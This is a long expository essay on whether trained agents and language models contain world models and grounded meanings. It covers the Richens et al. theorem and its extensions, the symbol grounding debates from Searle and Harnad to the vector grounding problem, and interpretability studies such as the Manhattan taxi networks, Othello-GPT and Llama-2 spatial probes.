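Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, ten agents for each amount of experience, and then gave them goals of various depths. These are some of the mean errors in the recovered probabilities:

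| Steps of experience | Error at depth 10 | Error at depth 100 | Error at depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The method still recovered the probabilities fairly accurately, which suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover them in practice.

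But these agents already had world models, since each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with those estimates. The recovery method had no access to the estimates, so the experiment shows that an engineer can recover a model from behaviour. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model ends up containing one.

The errors also stop falling beyond a depth of about 100. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts well by the standards of its own model, the method recovers that model, even if it is wrong. A robot that wrongly thinks the door opens half the time will switch from bell to lamp at 5 instead of 3. The remaining errors in the table are probably the agents' own mistakes, since agents with more experience had smaller errors.

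### Coin tosses and hidden states

Most real agents can't see everything around them, and many choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

The guarantee holds for agents that choose at random only if their failure rate is below one half. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between lamp and bell succeeds half the time, whatever the value of *k*, so its failure rate is never more than one half even though its bets contain no information about the door. Below that limit, an engineer can use whichever signal the robot gives more often, but the guarantee is weaker than for an agent that never chooses at random. With 25 pushes, a probability of 0.5 and no failures, the error is at most about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

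Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original goal for ten pushes covers all 1,024 possible orders of openings and failures. A goal in the new proof offers only two sequences, such as the door opening on the next push or staying shut for the next *m* pushes. With the same door, the robot prefers the second sequence when *m* is 3, because 0.7³ is 0.34, which is more than 0.3. It prefers the first when *m* is 4, because 0.7⁴ is 0.24. From these two choices, an engineer can calculate that the door's probability of opening is between 0.28 and 0.32, which is more precise than the result from the original ten-push goal. For agents that don't choose at random, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, which is faster than the 1/√*n* of the original bound.

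The result for hidden states is stranger because it applies even to a robot with no working sensors, to which every state looks the same. After giving its signal, the robot can move at random, and because there is no time limit, it will eventually push the door as often as the goal requires. It doesn't have to know when it is at the door, but it needs the probability to give the right signal at the start. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so, and that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

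This works because the goals are about the states of the environment. If the goals were about the robot's observations, and all its observations were the same, the best policy wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from it. Cifuentes leaves open how much one could recover in less extreme cases. The theorem therefore doesn't refute the view that only observations and actions must match the world. An agent whose goals concern only its future observations may need to predict only those observations, not what causes them, like the passenger in a perfect simulator.

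### Competence in places

The theorem's standard of competence applies to every goal up to a given depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that real agents meet it. They prove that for any failure rate below 1, a less-than-optimal agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, an agent that achieves 99% of the best possible success on each step will achieve about 5% of it on a goal that requires 300 such steps in a row.

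Their proof covers only agents that choose each action from the current state and goal, whereas Richens and colleagues allow agents with memory. It is consistent with the original theorem, which fixes the depth in advance. But it makes the theorem's guarantee of near-perfect accuracy at great depths less useful, because an imperfect agent without memory can't keep the same failure rate as the depth increases.

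Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent one transition at a time. Each goal gives the agent a choice between neighbouring numbers of successes, such as exactly two or exactly three door openings in ten pushes. An ideal robot prefers *r* openings to *r* + 1 when the door's probability of opening is at most (*r* + 1)/11. If that probability is 0.3, the robot bets on three openings over either two or four, so its choices show that the true value lies between 3/11 and 4/11. In their tests, the guaranteed error at depth 100 was about 0.7%, compared with 5.3% under the earlier bound.

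However, to certify a transition, the engineer must already know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. The method can therefore be used to check what a robot has learned about a door, but not to discover how the door behaves. Lu and colleagues also prove that where an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour is good. If the robot always takes the long way round, it may wrongly believe that the door is jammed, or it may know that the door opens and plan badly.

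They illustrate uneven competence with a maze of 625 states. The agent consistently found near-optimal routes when they put a key and a door at certified transitions, but it often went round in loops when they put a pen and paper at uncertified ones. These agents, too, planned with an explicit model, so the test shows that an incomplete model can be good enough for some goals. It has no bearing on whether a competent agent needs a model at all.

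### From "need" to "contain"

Richens and colleagues changed "need" to "contain" in the title of a later version of their paper, *General agents contain world models*. "Contain" is better because "need" suggests that the agent uses the model to decide what to do. They say their theorem doesn't show this and supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

Even the word "contain" can mislead, because the theorem proves that the whole policy, with its responses to many different goals, determines the transition probabilities. It doesn't identify any internal state that represents them. Suppose the robot carries a printed card with the right signal for each value of *k*. An engineer could work out from the card that the door opens on about 30% of pushes, but the robot only looks up one line at a time, and no line contains that number.

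A defender could reply that a card that covered every goal would be impossibly large. The environment in the experiment has 100 pairs of state and action, so a simple goal can specify any of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, sets of them, and combining goals into sequences adds more. Yet 2,000 transition probabilities describe the whole environment. An agent with limited memory that could handle all those goals would have to calculate its responses from something compact, and the probabilities are the obvious candidate. This is a good argument for internal representations, but it relies on limited memory as well as on the theorem. The proof requires competence at only a small set of goals to recover one probability, and the answers to those goals would fit on a card.

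The theorem still improves considerably on the earlier results. It excludes a fixed putter, a spring or a rock, because none of them has a policy for achieving new goals. In the theorem by Virgo and colleagues, an observer may choose what beliefs to attribute to an agent, and a doorstop can count as having a belief. The present theorem requires the recovered numbers to agree with the environment's probabilities, so they can be wrong. The policy must therefore correspond to the world by covariation, since the robot would have to behave differently if the door opened more often. Whether some part of the robot also represents the door depends on how the robot produces its responses.

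The recovered model can also leave out what causes what. If fire and smoke appear in the same time step, the transition probabilities include how often they occur together, but not which causes the other. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue new goals in the same environment without knowing this, but it would need to know it to cope with some changes in the environment. An agent that has learned only that smoke and fire go together can't tell what to expect once someone installs a smoke machine.

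Nor does the theorem count against organisational constructs, which an agent can have alongside accurate transition probabilities.

The theorem also assumes that the agent understands its goals. The engineer's instructions mention the door, pushing and opening, and the recovery method uses the same list of states and actions. To respond correctly, a robot must already connect the word "door" in its instructions with the door in front of it, or at least behave as though it did. The proof does not explain how an agent could acquire this connection.

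## What connects a symbol to the thing it stands for?

When an engineer tells a robot to push the door, the robot has to connect the word "door" with the actual door. Without that connection, the robot could look the word up in a dictionary but would find only more words. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is whatever connects a symbol to the thing it stands for, beyond its links to other symbols.

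### The room and the dictionary

Harnad built on the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a book of rules that mention only the characters' shapes. Chinese speakers outside pass in messages, and the person follows the rules to pass back replies. The speakers think they are having a normal conversation, but the person understands none of it. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only follows rules about the shapes of symbols, doesn't understand them either.

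*Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) describes two common replies to Searle's Chinese room argument. The systems reply says that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book and work without the room, and would still only be manipulating shapes. The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with cameras and microphones. On Searle's view, as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts it, these supply "just more Chinese". His answer to the robot reply is less convincing. The signals from a camera vary with what is in front of it, and tracking theories don't require whoever handles the signals to know this, just as they don't require a frog's neurons to know that they are responding to flies.

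Harnad was concerned with meaning more than understanding. The speakers outside the room can read its messages, but the meaning they find is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase of Harnad's that *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes. He asked how symbols could have a meaning that belongs to the system itself, and compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

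*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises Harnad's own solution, which was to ground a basic set of symbols in the senses through iconic and categorical representations. An iconic representation is an analogue of the pattern that an object produces in the senses. A categorical representation keeps only the features that distinguish one kind of object from another. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the words "horse with stripes". Harnad expected neural networks to learn the categories and a symbolic system to combine their names.

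### Three objects and six interpretations

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world that causes our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman objected a year later that this would leave us knowing almost nothing about that world. His objection also counts against the idea that a big enough dictionary would need no senses to link its words to things, because the connections between its words would fit only one set of things in the world.

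Suppose a theory's only claim is that some relation *R* holds between a first thing and a second, between the second and a third, and in no other case. Take any three objects, such as a fire, an alarm button and a train driver. They form nine ordered pairs, so if any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, there are 2⁹ = 512 relations among them. Six of these have the required pattern, one for each order in which we could list the objects. The theory would be just as true of three spoons, so its truth requires only that at least three things exist. The Ramsey sentence about white phosphorus was weak for the same reason.

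Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that even a complete list of true sentences would not settle what their words refer to. If we moved every name to the next object and adjusted the predicates to compensate, the same sentences would still be true.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the fire" | the fire | the button |
| "the button" | the button | the driver |
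| "the driver" | the driver | the fire |
| "burns" | applies to the fire | applies to the button |
| "alerts" | relates the button to the driver | relates the driver to the fire |

"The fire burns" is true on both interpretations, because on the shifted one it means that the button has a certain property, which it does. "The button alerts the driver" is also true on both, and "The driver burns" is false on both. Every other sentence in this small language also has the same truth value on both. Three objects can be rearranged in six ways, counting the one that leaves them where they are, so there are six interpretations that we cannot distinguish by listing true sentences.

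The natural reply is that fires, not buttons, cause people to say "fire". Putnam answered that we could reinterpret the word "cause" too. David Lewis replied in 1984 that the causal connection itself limits what "fire" can mean, whether or not anyone describes it. This seems right, because the passenger's internal item for smoke appears when smoke reaches the passenger's eyes, however anyone interprets "cause". But Lewis thereby concedes that something besides the symbols must fix what they refer to.

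Fixing what a few symbols stand for can also fix what others stand for. Suppose the predicates "burns" and "alerts" keep their ordinary interpretations. Then "The fire burns" and "The button alerts the driver" are both true only if "fire", "button" and "driver" refer to the usual objects.

### How few words can ground a dictionary

In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues worked out how few words a person would already need to know to learn all the others from definitions. They treated a dictionary as a graph with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines.

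| Word | Content words in its definition |
|---|---|
| fire | burning |
| burning | fire |
| danger | harm |
| harm | danger |
| smoke | fire |
| emergency | danger, fire |
| alarm | emergency |

A reader who knows none of these words can't learn any of them, because "fire" is defined using "burning" and "burning" using "fire". A reader who knows "fire" and "danger" can learn the other five by looking them up in the right order, so these two words are a grounding set. In general, a set of words grounds a dictionary exactly when it includes at least one word from every circle of definitions. This dictionary has two circles of two words each, so it has four minimal grounding sets, each with two words.

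To shrink a real dictionary, the researchers removed every word that was not used to define any other word, then repeated this with the remaining words until there were none left to remove. In the example, "smoke" and "alarm" go first and then "emergency". They called what remains the Kernel. It can define the rest of the dictionary, but it is larger than necessary. Finding the smallest subset that can still define everything else is a hard computational problem. Their software solved it for two small dictionaries and, after several days, came close to the minimum for two large ones.

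| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

In each case, about one word in seventy is enough. The publishers of the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries for learners of English meant to define everything with 2,000 chosen words, but they didn't keep to the list and left some words undefined.

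Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues made some generous simplifications to get these numbers. They used only the first meaning of each word and ignored word order and small words such as "if" and "not". The sets also aren't simply lists of things a parent could point to. Of the 373 words for the Cambridge dictionary, 314 came from a densely connected part of the Kernel called the Core. Core words tend to be common and learned young, but they are less concrete on average than the other words in the Kernel. The researchers expect people to learn words through both the senses and definitions throughout life, and think it almost certainly false that people learn one minimal set through the senses and everything else from definitions. But they argue that people have to learn some words first, through experience.

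A term learned only through other terms can still be connected to the world through them. "Emergency" needs no counterpart of its own in the world if "fire" and "danger" have theirs. But a student who learns only that post-utopian novels show colonial alienation, and that colonial alienation is what post-utopian novels show, has learned two terms that are defined by each other and connected to nothing in the world.

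Inheritance also depends on the quality of the definitions. "A large tree with smooth grey bark" helps a walker recognise a beech, but it also fits some trees that aren't beeches. That definition therefore can't be what makes "beech" refer only to beeches, and most people who use the word couldn't give a better one.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

A language model learns from far more text than any dictionary contains. It splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers), and learns to predict the next token. If it receives only text, it seems to be in the same position as the reader of the Chinese dictionary.

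Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a language model trained only on text can't learn meaning. They illustrated this with a thought experiment, which Coelho Mollo and Millière retell in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals, though it has never seen a coconut or a tree on land. It then cuts the cable and answers both islanders itself.

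Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when an islander asked, for example, how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now answer such questions well, so that prediction has not held up. But they also used the octopus to argue that its messages would lack meaning even if nobody noticed it was impersonating an islander, and good answers alone don't refute that.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that reference is the wrong thing to look for. They defend a version of conceptual role semantics, in which an internal state gets its meaning from its relations to other internal states. "Unicorn" can therefore have a meaning although it refers to nothing. On this account, we have to examine how a model's states relate to one another to tell whether they have meaning, because we can't tell from the model's design or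 training data.

Conceptual role explains the meaning of "if" and "and" well, and perhaps that of organisational constructs. If "emergency" serves only to connect fires and accidents to calls for help, a model that has learned those connections has learned most of what there is to know about the word. But Putnam's shifted interpretation preserves every connection between sentences, so conceptual role alone can't determine that "fire" refers to fires. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they don't claim that conceptual role alone determines reference. Anyone checking whether a model's report of a fire is true still needs to know what the report is about.

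*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests a middle position, in which the right patterns of co-occurrence between words are enough for grounding if they are "caused in the right way". Putnam's argument doesn't apply to this proposal, because the causes are outside the pattern. But it is hard to say which causes are the right ones.

### Borrowing a word from its users

The causal link between a word and what it refers to might simply run through other speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants at a picnic that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, while Luke, a logic student, sends the same sentence as a text message. Luke has read one short article about Peano, which contained only that claim. The claim is false, because Gödel proved the result. The ants' pattern isn't about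 anyone, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his only real belief about "Peano" is true of Gödel. His word refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

Putnam had made the same point with trees. Someone who can't tell beeches from elms still says something false when they call an elm a beech, because they share the word with a community that includes experts. In another of his examples, a planet called Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have drawn the same inferences from the word "water" while talking about different liquids.

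If so little is enough for Luke's word to refer, perhaps it is enough for a model's too. Each word in the text a model learns from has a history of use that connects it to something. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the question is whether a model belongs to the community of speakers, and they leave it open. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging text. If Izzy became fluent, most people would accept that his "Peano" referred to Peano. The example shows that a speaker can refer to things without having sensed them. It is less helpful for understanding models, because Izzy has a human mind and presumably means something when he writes "Get me out of here!"

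A speaker's intentions may be what connects a word to the thing it stands for. Saul Kripke held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person it came from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't using it to talk about the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that intentions are always necessary. In one example, Sita thinks she sees a flying mammal caught in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge her statement false, so her intention must have determined which kind of bat she meant. They conclude that a model with no such intentions hasn't said anything definite.

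They accept that an intention can be implicit, as a child's may be, but deny that language models have even implicit ones. One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket. This is true only of the initial vector. As the model processes a sentence, it combines that vector with information from the surrounding words, so the two uses of "bat" produce different internal states. Their other main reason is that training teaches a model to predict tokens, so any intention it had would be to predict tokens. This is a better argument, but it assumes that the training task determines what the internal states are for.

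*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also suggests that a model which merely inherits a causal link to the world through human text might lack reference unless its own states have acquired functions that involve the world.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term "vector grounding problem" for the question of how a model's vectors could be about anything besides other vectors. They distinguish five things researchers mean by "grounding".

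| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example for the word "fire" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and a thing in the world | the fire in the carriage |
| Sensorimotor | a word and sensory or motor representations | a mental image of flames |
| Relational | a word and other words | "smoke", "burning" |
| Communicative | two speakers' interpretations | passenger and driver agree which fire they mean |
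| Epistemic | a word and a store of information | an entry in a safety database |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to something that needn't be a representation. The other kinds link one representation to another and don't explain how either connects to the world. An image of a horse also needs something to connect it to horses, so the two philosophers reject Harnad's solution. Harnad could reply that his categories are more than images. In the dictionary study, he and his colleagues describe people learning a category by trial and error, with feedback on whether they were right. Learning this way gives the category a causal link to its members and a history of correction.

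Coelho Mollo and Millière take roughly these two conditions from tracking theories: an internal state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it does. A model trained on text can meet the first condition. Fires affect what people write about fires, so the model's states can carry information about fires indirectly. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also rely on indirect information.

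For the second condition, they appeal mainly to the training that follows text prediction. In a common method, people pick the better of two answers, and developers adjust the model to make such answers more likely. If people judge only by accuracy, an internal state that carries information about the world persists because it helps the model give true answers. The state's function is then to track the world. It can fail at this, so the model can be wrong about a fire and still be representing fires.

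More tentatively, they argue that text prediction alone could sometimes be enough. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the sentences. They think this is most likely in narrow domains such as board games, where the position strictly determines which moves are legal.

The appeal to history has an odd consequence for two models with exactly the same numbers inside, if one got them through the full course of training and the other arrived at them by an extraordinary coincidence after text prediction alone. The models would answer every question identically, but according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, some states that are about the world in the first model would not be about it in the second. A conceptual role theorist would give the states of both models the same meanings.

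The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if meaning depended on a fairly marginal stage of training, since models are already impressive without that stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and meaning are separate matters, because a simple animal can have meaningful states and a complicated machine can lack them.

Cojocariu (2026) raises a harder problem in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*: a frog that snaps at the wrong things goes hungry, but training selects a model's states for producing language that human judges approve of. On his view, the model is connected to the world only through the judges.

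Human selection doesn't by itself stop a state from representing the world. Breeders choose which homing pigeons to keep, but a pigeon's sense of direction isn't about breeders. However, a breeder checks whether the bird has come home, while a person judging a model's answer may check only whether it sounds true. If the judges share a misconception, training will favour answers that repeat it. The function of a state inside the model might then be to track the facts or to track what judges believe, much as the frog's state might be about food or about small dark specks. Training avoids some of this ambiguity when it runs a program the model has written and rewards the model if the program works.

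### Cameras, tools and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that giving a system images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient to connect its symbols to the things they stand for. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and nothing in its training checks either against the scene. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps for a robot to carry out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the model's words are no better grounded than they were without the robot.

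RT-2 is different because its developers trained it to turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series as newer examples. These models learn from a combination of images, language, body positions and records of actions. Some of the models' internal states persist because those states help the robot act successfully. If a robot learned "door" this way, doors themselves would have helped to shape the internal state that the word triggers.

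*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) is more pessimistic, holding that neither multimodal training nor retrieval, in which a model looks up documents, had closed the gap by early 2026. This claim is plausible for retrieval, which mostly supplies more text. Whether it is plausible for multimodal training depends on whether the training rewards matching the world or only matching pictures to words.

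Tools make it harder to tell what has the meaning. An agent might combine a language model with a memory, a search engine and a sensor on the door. The sensor could then connect "door" to the door, and the content might belong to the whole system rather than to the language model. The 2026 post suggests that different components may acquire content in different ways.

*Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (2026) questions whether words need to stand for things. It proposes that a model's tokens might represent activities and that sequences of tokens might represent successful practices, so an agent could predict what comes next by remembering what happened last time. A shout of "Fire!" can empty a carriage this way because it has worked before. But a passenger who suspects that the smoke comes from a smoke machine needs to ask whether there is a fire, which requires the word to stand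 for fires.

Even a well-grounded state may not match a human word. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's unusual training could lead it to sort things into categories that people don't use. For example, the state that usually accompanies "door" might also cover some gates and leave out revolving doors. Researchers can't discover this from the model's vocabulary, so they have to look at when the state occurs and what changes when they alter it.

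## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers have three main ways to find out how a network's internal states relate to the world. They can read information off a state, change the state, or train the network on a new task. Most of the networks they have studied are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. The vectors between layers are called the network's activations.

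To read a state, researchers train a probe to predict some quantity from the activations, then test it on new examples. They often score it by R², the share of the variation in the quantity that the predictions explain. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A high score shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The score also means little without a baseline. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, predicted the locations of street intersections from a trained network's activations with an R² of 0.99, but an untrained network of the same design gave 0.53.

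An intervention changes a network's activations while it is running. If the output changes as expected, the network was using the information in those activations. Transfer is a more demanding test. A network whose knowledge is organised as a world model should learn a new task about the same world from few examples, because it already represents the states on which the answers depend.

### A taxi with a good map that gets lost

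Beckmann and colleagues were re-examining a well-known negative result from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), in which Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as "N" or "SW", and the network learned to predict the next direction. One network was trained only on shortest routes, and 97% of the routes it then produced were the shortest possible. Another was trained on random walks.

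Nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal, but that is weak evidence that they had learned a map. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested sequences of turns instead of single turns. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. On a test of whether the networks followed this rule, where a true map scores 1, the random-walk network scored 0.50 and the shortest-route network 0.10. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes, it contained flyovers and streets that ran in impossible directions. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random copying errors added at the network's error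 rate, was far less distorted.

Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. The network's activations contain a distinct vector for nearly every intersection, and it uses these vectors to choose moves. In one experiment, when a taxi was one move from its destination, they subtracted the vector for its intersection and added the vector for another intersection from which a different move was correct. The network chose the correct move for the new intersection in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when the researchers used the vectors of random intersections. The network also has a "goal compass", a pattern of activity that encodes the direction of the destination. Setting the compass to north sends the taxi north. Without the compass, the taxi still makes legal turns but has great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

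The illegal turns came mostly from the network's false belief about where it was, rather than from a bad map. The vectors for about 4,500 intersections share a space of 1,600 dimensions and lie mostly within 244 of them, so they overlap. When a long ride is still far from its destination, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and the vector for another intersection can become the most active. The network then makes a turn that would be legal there. Vafa and colleagues' test rides made these errors more common because they typically started 32 moves from their destination, compared with 9 for the training rides. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

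The same methods give a much less favourable picture of the shortest-route network.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection along a street read correctly | 23.5% | 89.2% |
| Typical error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 18.1° |
| Test rides without an illegal turn | 71.7% | 91.5% |
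| Rides that succeed despite repeated detours | 0.0% | 63.1% |

Vafa and colleagues' own probe identified the correct intersection in 91% of cases for the shortest-route network, so the result in the first row depends partly on how the network's internal representations are read. This network could find its way with a sense of direction and an inaccurate map, unless it was diverted. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, only 6% of its routes remained valid. The theorem on extracting a model from a policy assumes competence across many goals, and neither network was competent on every ride in these tests.

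### The board inside Othello-GPT

This line of research began with the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games written as lists of moves. It never saw the rules or a board, but its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so the model had not just memorised games.

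Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. A more flexible probe was wrong about 1.7%, compared with 26% when applied to an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe's output showed a changed disc, and compared the network's moves with those that would be legal on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left alone. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, which suggests that the network computes its moves from the board rather than looking up familiar positions.

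The linear probes failed because they used the wrong categories, black and white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. "Mine" means black on Black's turns and white on White's, so no fixed weighted sum can convert it into a colour. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked, and adding vectors to the network's activations was enough to control its moves.

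A network's representation of a board can differ from a human's in other ways too. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found that a transformer trained on Sudoku solutions organises the grid by rows, columns and boxes, the units to which the rules apply, rather than cell by cell. All of these networks share structure with their worlds, but a probe that assumes a human's representation can miss it.

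Later work confirmed the Othello result and qualified it. Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) found the board layout in seven language models of different designs. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, 2023) could still read the board with a linear probe in a single-layer version, although that network does not appear to use this information to choose its moves. On Vafa and colleagues' tests, the network trained on random games did well, while for most pairs of openings that led to the same board, one trained on championship games failed to treat the two openings alike. As with the taxis, a network learned more about its world from random behaviour than from expert behaviour, presumably because experts visit only a small part of it.

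### Coordinates read off place names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the real world in Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for these places and 0.84 for the year in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

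Gurnee and Tegmark noted that a model might store only which country each place is in, and the probe could learn where the countries are from its training examples. To check, they left one country at a time out of those examples. The average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The probe tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction but in the wrong place, which they considered weak evidence that the model itself represents space.

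Most of the accuracy seems to come from sorting places by country. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which record only which words tend to appear near each other. These gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. For example, names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and names of places further west were closer to "UCLA" and "Purdue". The smallest Llama-2 model did much better, at 0.88, but putting every place at the average position of its country would give about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between the model's predicted latitudes and the true latitudes was only 0.35.

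*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how much a probe can learn from a name's spelling. Spelling accounts for half to two thirds of Gurnee and Tegmark's scores for the world and the United States, but the models capture most of what spelling doesn't explain. For New York, the scores don't show whether the probe is reading a map of the city or clues in the names. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that models without special training show almost no spatial order among locations in Los Angeles.

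So these models contain real information about places, but a list of facts such as "Lyon is in France" would supply much of it. That is enough for covariation. A map must also preserve the relations between places, and the evidence for this is much weaker than in the taxi network. Llama-2 is an old model, and current ones may well do better.

### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse to its path. Newton explained the ellipse by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would make the same step. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. Then they gave it further training to predict the strength of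 the force, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*².

Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, one of which made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)). A learner with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

For a world with a limited number of states, their general test of transfer is to give each state a random label, 0 or 1, train the network on a few labelled examples, and see how it labels the rest. A network organised around the states should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same state, and often give different labels to sequences that lead to different ones. In Othello, a transformer trained on games scored 0.70 for matching labels when the states were the same and 0.62 for differing labels when they were different. An untrained one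 scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training had improved neither score. Another kind of network, retrained to draw the board, often got discs wrong but drew a board with the right legal moves, so it seemed to group boards by what a player could do next.

This is consistent with the results of the interventions on Othello-GPT, because a network can compute its moves from the board without making the board readily available for other tasks. A network that groups states by legal moves can also have a full map. The taxi network gives similar vectors to intersections with the same legal turns, but it can still distinguish almost all the intersections. Beckmann and colleagues think the grouping helps, because confusing two such intersections still results in a legal turn.

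Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the missing force partly to how Vafa and colleagues had presented the data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated vector, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could see.

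| Past positions available | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

A network with only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long path. It has to work out the next position from something like

*next* ≈ 2 × *current* − *previous* + *acceleration* × (*time step*)²,

and the acceleration comes from the force. A network with a hundred positions can do without the force, and it predicted more accurately. Ellipses are no less real than forces, so both networks had a state that matched something. Which one they had depended on what the task required. However, Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so their results show that the force is present in the second network but not that the network would apply it to a new problem.

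### Telling a bag of heuristics from a world model

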